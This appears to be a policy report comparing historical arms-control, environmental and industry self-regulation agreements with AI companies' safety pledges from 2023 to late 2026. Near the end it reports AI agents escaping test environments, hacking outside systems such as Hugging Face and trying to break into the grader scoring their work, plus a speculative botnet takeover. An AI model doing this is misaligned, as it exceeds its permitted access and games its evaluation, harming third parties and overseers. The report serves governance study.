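Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors told them the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but without inspectors it had no convincing way to prove this. The lack of inspections also helped the Soviet Union hide its own violations. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United States still alleges violations by Russia and North Korea, that Russia alleges violations by the United States, and that none of the convention's 189 members has ever used its right to withdraw.

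### The cyber-espionage pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying and had no legal force, but it had the threat of American penalties behind it. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking in May 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's visit American officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

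Security firms that investigate break-ins could often trace an intrusion to a group in China. It was harder to show that the thieves meant to help a company, which would break the pledge, rather than an intelligence service. In June 2016 one of these firms, FireEye, reported that intrusions by the Chinese groups it followed had dropped sharply. But the drop began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also attributed it to Xi's reorganization of the military and to publicity about Chinese hacking.

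By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers. The two countries were already in a trade war, and with tariffs in place Beijing may have felt it had less to lose by breaking the pledge. If so, China's restraint had depended on a threat of punishment that the pledge did not mention, and it weakened once the United States was already punishing China for other reasons.

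### What inspection and trade measures added

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They finished in May 1991, having eliminated 2,692. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction, and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile in about 2008, and they announced this in 2014. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. With no court to turn to, the United States left the treaty in August 2019, which also freed Russia from the ban. Washington also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building missiles of the kind it banned. The inspections had allowed each side to trust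 that the other had destroyed its old missiles, but they provided no way to punish a country for building new ones.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to stop trading these chemicals with nonmembers, so a country could not profit by staying out and selling to members. From 1990, richer members also helped pay poorer members' costs. Nearly every country joined, and *Lessons for COP30* credits the protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

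Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of one banned chemical, CFC-11, than compliance would explain. They hadn't needed anyone's permission to take the air samples. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on the producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

It is hard to say how much the trade measures contributed to this success. Industry had substitutes for CFCs, and NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* describes the protocol as narrowly focused on one big problem. The trade measures may have worked so well partly because compliance was affordable.

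### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who has compared such codes across industries, finds that they appear where the public considers an industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

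In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the codes changed anything by comparing American chemical companies inside and outside the program between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions that factories must report to the federal government, adjusting for each chemical's harmfulness and each factory's size. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and after the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

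*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three problems that can produce such a result. Poor performers may join for the good name (adverse selection). Members may make less effort once they have it (moral hazard). Companies that do nothing also share in any improvement to the industry's reputation (free riding).

Because the companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot prove that membership made any of them worse. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency. The study does show that signing the code was not evidence of better conduct. The study was possible only because a federal law required members and non-members alike to publish their emissions. The association later added outside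 verification, starting with a mandatory security program. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists such third-party checks among the marks of successful schemes, along with pressure from activists or the threat of regulation.

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced plant staff to inspect one another's reactors. It has no legal authority over the utilities and does not replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found. But the utilities gave it ample power to pressure individual members because they recognized, as an NRC document puts it, that any one operator's conduct affects them all.

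Over the following decades, a typical reactor's output rose from about 63 percent of its maximum in the 1980s to about 91 percent, and automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, since the government also tightened its own rules after the accident and a reactor makes more money when it runs without interruption.

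Nuclear companies also faced the threat of penalties. Federal law makes them share the cost of a major accident at any plant, and the nuclear blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The regulator could also close a plant, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its managers, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Peer review had real force there, but the plant was already closed and losing money every day.

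James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists in his slides what made its position unusual: the industry had a single transforming accident, regional utilities that competed little, nearly identical technology, and no worries about trade secrets. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Even in nuclear power, the arrangement may depend on the established utilities, since E&E News reported that several reactor start-ups have balked at joining.

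### Why governments still choose informality

Despite this uneven record, governments make many informal agreements because they can do so quickly and quietly. Lipson, in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls such agreements "willows, not oaks" because they are easy to revise when circumstances change.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, an arms control treaty, in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. President Reagan repeatedly accused the Soviets of violating it. Yet both countries restricted certain long-range weapons to stay within its limits, and the United States continued to do so after the treaty would have expired. Each country could watch the other's launchers by satellite and knew that the other could build more.

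The postwar monetary system fared worse. The United States formally promised to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and it could keep that promise only because European central banks quietly agreed not to ask for much gold. Germany and France stopped holding back when they decided that Washington had abandoned its own unspoken promise to control inflation. Unwritten terms are easy to accept, but each side can decide for itself what they require and when the other has broken them.

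Lipson also points out a drawback of skipping ratification. A ratification debate shows how much support an agreement has at home and brings together people willing to defend it later. A leader who makes a deal privately saves time but leaves a successor free to drop it.

### Whether a good record proves anything

States keep most of their agreements, and few agreements carry serious penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this record may not be good news for gentlemen's agreements, in an article reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007). They define the "depth" of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that most agreements are shallow, so states have little reason to cheat and there is little need for punishment.

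In one illustration, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter both from cheating. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting, so it requires the threat of longer retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues find examples in arms control of agreements that were kept but required little. The superpowers kept their promises not to put nuclear weapons in space or on the seabed, but neither had cost-effective plans to put any there. SALT II allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which makes Reagan's compliance less impressive. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF Treaty required more of both sides with no provision for enforcement, but they doubt that it counts for much,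 because the Soviet system whose plans it restricted was disappearing. The same doubt applies to the nuclear cuts of 1991.

They were attacking what they call the "managerial" school, led by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. Chayes and Chayes had argued in 1993 that states generally tend to comply, because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials then follow the rules routinely, and recalculating the advantage of every promise would take too much effort. When states do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or unforeseen changes. In their view, sanctions are costly and rarely used, and it works better to help the states that cannot comply and make the others explain themselves publicly until deliberate violators run out of excuses.

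The managerial view also offers a reply to the charge of shallowness, since a loose agreement can lead to a serious one. The ozone treaties support this. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, and the binding limits of the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. However, those deeper limits came with trade measures, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The Soviet biological weapons program is the hardest case for the managerial view, because the ban was clear and the government spent heavily to break it.

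Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water instead, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school argues that the new rule worked because it was easy to check. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because ports could not punish discharges that nobody saw. For AI, the example favors rules about things an inspector can find, such as computer chips, over rules about how a company behaves.

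Statistical evidence suggests that treaties work better with enforcement. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman reviewed 224 studies of treaties among more than two countries. Treaties on trade and finance mostly had their intended effects, but those on security, human rights, the environment and other matters mostly did not. In this second group, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design feature linked to better results, while transparency and oversight showed no such link.

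That is a serious warning about relying on inspection alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The review leaves out agreements between two countries, which make up most nuclear arms control. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case compliance attributed to the penalties would have happened without them. Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects around the time of signing than when treaties came into legal force, which fits the managerial view better than its rival.

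### How closely these cases resemble AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that earlier agreements show similar mechanisms are feasible but do not guarantee that they would work for AI. The largest difference is how fast AI advances. About six years passed between the first test of Russia's forbidden missile and a public American accusation. The Soviet biological program stayed officially secret for some 17 years after the ban took effect. The cyber-espionage pledge was about three years old when the United States brought charges. Finke cites an estimate that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A breach that took even one year to discover could therefore put the trailing side ahead before anyone retaliated.

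The activities that were discovered quickly were nuclear explosions and releases of gases that spread through the atmosphere. A large data center is visible from above and uses a lot of electricity, but observers can't tell from either fact whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

AI also develops too quickly for the patient approach that worked for ozone. The ozone layer was thinning slowly and at a roughly steady rate, so governments could spend two years on research before they restricted anything. Finke suggests reversing the order for AI. Governments would immediately limit the computing power used in training, and a new organization would have five years to work out when they could safely relax the limit. A country could leave on four months' notice, because a rival outside the agreement might build a frontier data center in about that time.

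The small number of leading developers is more encouraging. Four American companies and a few Chinese ones lead the field, which is closer to the test moratorium's three governments than to the Montreal Protocol's nearly 200. Poirier and Hoffman found signs that treaties negotiated in smaller groups have larger effects. But outsiders can weaken a small agreement, as France did in 1960 and China did before 2019, and open-weight models let outsiders catch up faster than France or China could by building their own bombs or missiles.

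The most important consideration is what the parties would give up. Bush and Gorbachev gave up weapons that had become a burden, while AI companies would be slowing down their main product. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that governments own nuclear weapons while private companies build AI, and that more powerful models are both more useful and more dangerous. He contrasts a CFC market of about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol with the $4 trillion value of the chipmaker Nvidia. A market's size and a company's market value are not comparable, but the gap is so large that his point still holds.

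The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel to an AI agreement than the 1991 cuts, because both sides stopped something their own weapons designers badly wanted to continue. The cyber-espionage pledge is closer still in other ways, since it involved the United States and China, conduct that is hard to see, and private companies that stood to gain. Hacking appears to have declined while China had reason to fear sanctions, although some of that decline came before the pledge.

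## Did AI companies keep the safety promises they made from 2023 to mid-2026?

AI companies made many public safety promises in the three years before the White House Accord of September 2026. They mostly kept the ones that required little sacrifice, such as promises to describe what a new model can do. They were worse at keeping promises to hold back. By July 2026 four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, although none had yet publicly faced a choice between keeping the pledge and falling behind.

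### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights (the learned parameters, which a thief could copy and run), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

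None of these eight commitments required a company to delay or cancel a model. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then released, while the September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but left the companies' commitments in place.

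A second set of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signatories, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do so, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

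That is a real promise of restraint, but it has two large gaps. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the authority to check whether a model had crossed them. Signatories could also change their approach later if they explained why, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. No law enforced either set of pledges, so a company that broke one risked only its reputation.

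### How much of it they could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the eight White House commitments, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole group settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple scored lowest at 13.

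All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. They averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no such models and passed by default. They scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but its company scores fit the lower one.) Eleven companies published no evidence of these security measures, and none earned full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

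A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies never agreed to publish evidence of compliance, except under their commitment to public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

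The study also can't show whether any company did something it wouldn't have done anyway. Downs and colleagues raised the same doubt about treaties. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

The main demand of the Seoul commitments, that each company publish a framework, is easier to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

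A company can also publish a framework that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and Cohere 8, and the median was 18. The standard is deliberately demanding, and the researchers' organization, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework. But a framework that matched the highest score on every criterion would have got 54 percent, so the newness of the field explains only part of the shortfall.

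The companies were weakest in some of the areas that matter most for restraint. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a clear limit, nobody outside the company can tell when the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model applies. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference.

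Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The overall grades were:

| Company | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Alibaba Cloud | D- |
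| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

Z.ai and Mistral still had not published a safety framework more than a year after the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one either, but they had never signed the Seoul commitments.

The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The grades therefore partly measure agreement with the institute's goals. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits. This finding is less open to that objection, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took these changes as a sign that the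 voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

All three assessments depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a careful company that publishes little can score below a careless one that documents its practices well. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful because it couldn't check them. Different methods also give different rankings. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but the index, which covers much more than that text, put Google DeepMind well ahead.

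King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's code because they had mandatory emissions reports. Researchers studying AI companies in these years had no comparable data, so they can say with some confidence which companies published more but know much less about which were safer.

### Reports that came late or not at all

Some lapses are easy to see without a scoring system. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report, then published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the March version was an experimental release that it had already tested for safety. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

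In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. In July, xAI launched even its most capable model at the time, Grok 4, without a model card. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's framework had promised to share evaluation results. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a model card in August.

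These disputes are hard to settle because the promises were loosely worded. The White House commitments called for reports on significant new releases, but they set no deadline and let each company decide which releases were significant. Google could call a model experimental even while millions of people could use it. A rule requiring a report on or before the day of release would have made the breach obvious and delayed the companies only briefly.

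xAI's framework also changed at about the same time. The draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. It also replaced many uses of "would" with "may". Where xAI had once promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, it now said only that it might do so. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public documents while improving what it does internally. But xAI gave no clear reasons for the changes, so outsiders had no way of knowing whether that had happened.

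### When a rival's conduct loosens the promise

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The new policy allowed it to release a high-risk model if it judged the safeguards sufficient.

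OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause about rivals. It would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public acknowledgment is the most useful condition because outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made it. The others depend on OpenAI's judgment, although outsiders could check some of the evidence about a rival's released model.

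AI safety policies have included exceptions for other developers' behavior since 2023. Anthropic's first policy, that year, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Google DeepMind's framework later allowed for decisions that compare a model's added risk with the risk from competitors. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival's model could do the same.

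A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's refusal to provide it may protect nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, adds that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But if every company measures itself against the others, one lax release can lower the standard for all of them.

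These clauses also don't deter rivals the way retaliation does in a repeated game. When OpenAI responds to a rival that cuts corners by relaxing its own safeguards, the rival may lose a few customers, but most of the added danger falls on the public. The clause protects OpenAI from being the only company that holds back, but it does little to stop a rival from cutting corners first.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The rewrite could tighten the rules, since the old ones had evidently not prevented the breach, or loosen them just as they began to constrain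 the company. Outsiders can tell which only if OpenAI publishes the old and new requirements side by side and explains each difference.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. It sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models became more dangerous. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

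Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compare the old and new versions in detail. These are the main changes:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if safeguards cannot keep risks acceptable | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
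| Future safeguards | Requirements set two levels ahead | Requirements for the next level only |
| Stopping theft of model weights by governments | Required at a higher level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must show how it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed; a higher one remains |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required |
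| Overall assessments of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if the report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

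Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have an extremely capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

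Anthropic's old policy started from a high standard that the company could lower if competitors fell short. As Williams and Freund put it, the new policy starts from a lower standard that Anthropic will raise if others do or if it has a clear lead. Neither condition is common in a close race. To meet the first, Anthropic must be confident that every serious rival has raised its standard. That confidence falls with each added rival, and Anthropic may know little about what a Chinese developer does internally.

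Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. One executive told TIME, in a remark repeated by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

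Anthropic (2026) also described practical difficulties in its announcement. Its models had come close to the policy's thresholds, but the tests were too crude to show whether they had crossed them. Governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth. A RAND study had found that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", so a strict reading of the policy might eventually have required Anthropic to do something no company could do alone.

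The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to judge that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one would force it to pay for expensive safeguards or stop. "If-then" promises generally have this weakness when the company that makes the promise also decides whether the condition has been met. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit in a Risk Report that the danger is high without having to stop, so it may report danger more honestly.

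It is much harder to say whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world less safe. The argument assumes that Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces the danger more than its models increase it. That may be true, but the company has an obvious interest in believing it. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and it might have moved governments to act, although the signal would have been weaker because training is easy to resume.

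Williams and Freund reacted badly to the revision at first but came to support it on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honor. But they observe that many people had taken the pledge as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. A pledge that sounds firmer than it is may win a company trust, staff and political goodwill for years. If the company drops the pledge just before it becomes burdensome, it keeps much of that benefit.

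The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment. Under version 3.0, the company may go ahead when it considers the industry-wide risk high, if it judges its own contribution small enough and its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve. At Seoul, companies committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Anthropic could answer that companies set those thresholds themselves and may revise their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did at length. That defense probably satisfies the wording, which shows how little the wording required. Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

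### What the pledges achieved

Voluntary promises still had some effect. Within a few months of Anthropic publishing the first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces how the Seoul commitments then led companies that had shown less interest to do the same. No developer had published a policy tying specific dangers to specific safeguards before September 2023, but twelve had done so by the end of 2025.

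At least one framework changed what a company did. Anthropic's policy required strong protections before it could deploy a model that might help a person with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. To meet this requirement, the company built classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In May 2025 it turned the protections on for a new model, although it was not certain that the policy required them. The protections took a lot of work, and the classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientific questions. Some other developers later introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons.

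The pledges probably also encouraged outside testing, though much of it is less independent than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing was complete only after "some period of broad internal use." Such testing can protect customers, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the model during that internal use.

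The pledges' most lasting effect may be on legislation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks much like the ones that companies first wrote voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The voluntary frameworks prepared the way for these laws much as the Vienna Convention did for the Montreal Protocol. Legislators might have acted without the pledges, but they would have had to invent the requirements themselves, and companies could have called them impractical.

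Building law on voluntary promises has a drawback. If a government can penalize a company for violating its own framework, the company has a reason to write a vague one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. The companies' lawyers may object to this, but Stelling and colleagues regard it as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

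### Which promises survived

The record looks more orderly when the promises are arranged by what they cost.

| Promise | What keeping it costs | Record to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what a model can do | Almost nothing | All 16 White House signatories did so |
| Publish a safety framework | Staff time and some exposure to criticism | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories did so |
| Publish safety results with each major release | A possible delay | Google was late with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI with Grok 4 |
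| Protect model weights | Money and slower research | 5 of 16 companies showed any evidence |
| Add safeguards before deploying a more dangerous model | Engineering work and some lost usefulness | Anthropic did so in May 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Possibly the company's place in the race | Four leading developers weakened or dropped the pledge |

Several companies failed to publish even a framework, so the effort a promise required doesn't fully explain whether companies kept it. Secrecy also distorts the figures on model weights. But companies promised more freely when a promise was unlikely to bind them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that companies with weaker models face less pressure to carry out what they write.

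The leading developers did sometimes hold back. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it did not release a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public until June. The February revision of Anthropic's policy had removed all references to cyber operations, so its published thresholds were probably not the reason for the restriction. OpenAI paused some training after its agents escaped. In both cases the company faced a specific danger that could have harmed its own customers or reputation, and self-interest alone might have been enough to make it hold back.

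These restraints were also limited. Anthropic could keep using Mythos and learning from it while withholding it from the public, and OpenAI paused only after a breach. Neither company gave up its competitive position to keep an earlier promise.

By mid-2026 the leading developers had begun to talk about pausing again, but on different terms. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

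## What did the AI companies promise in September 2026, and has anything slowed?

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies agreed that progress should slow. The pact their companies signed that month commits them to audits and oversight but sets no limit on speed. By early December Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks and held back some releases. Its rivals had shown little public sign of similar delays. An outside evaluator had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

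### Escaped agents and a staff petition

In mid-2026, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Such offers became more urgent that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the "grader" that scored their work.

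Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's guess about systems that did not yet exist, and the incidents are firmer evidence. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta also disclosed a testing incident, and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) includes Google among the companies with such incidents.

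After escapes at four companies, each had reason to think its own next model could be dangerous, whereas a single escape might have been the result of one company's bad management. In the game-theoretic model by Roussel and colleagues, a higher estimate of the danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where a joint pause can hold.

In a short statement published on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than the press reported. They include people who run the research, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

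The statement argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. It does not call on any company to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to begin designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved, and several other signatories had the authority to order that work.

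### Amodei's three steps

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face incident, and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also answered an old objection to pausing, that nobody knows what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was sound in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Today's models can do both, and he argues that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

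His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators ongoing access. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
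3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

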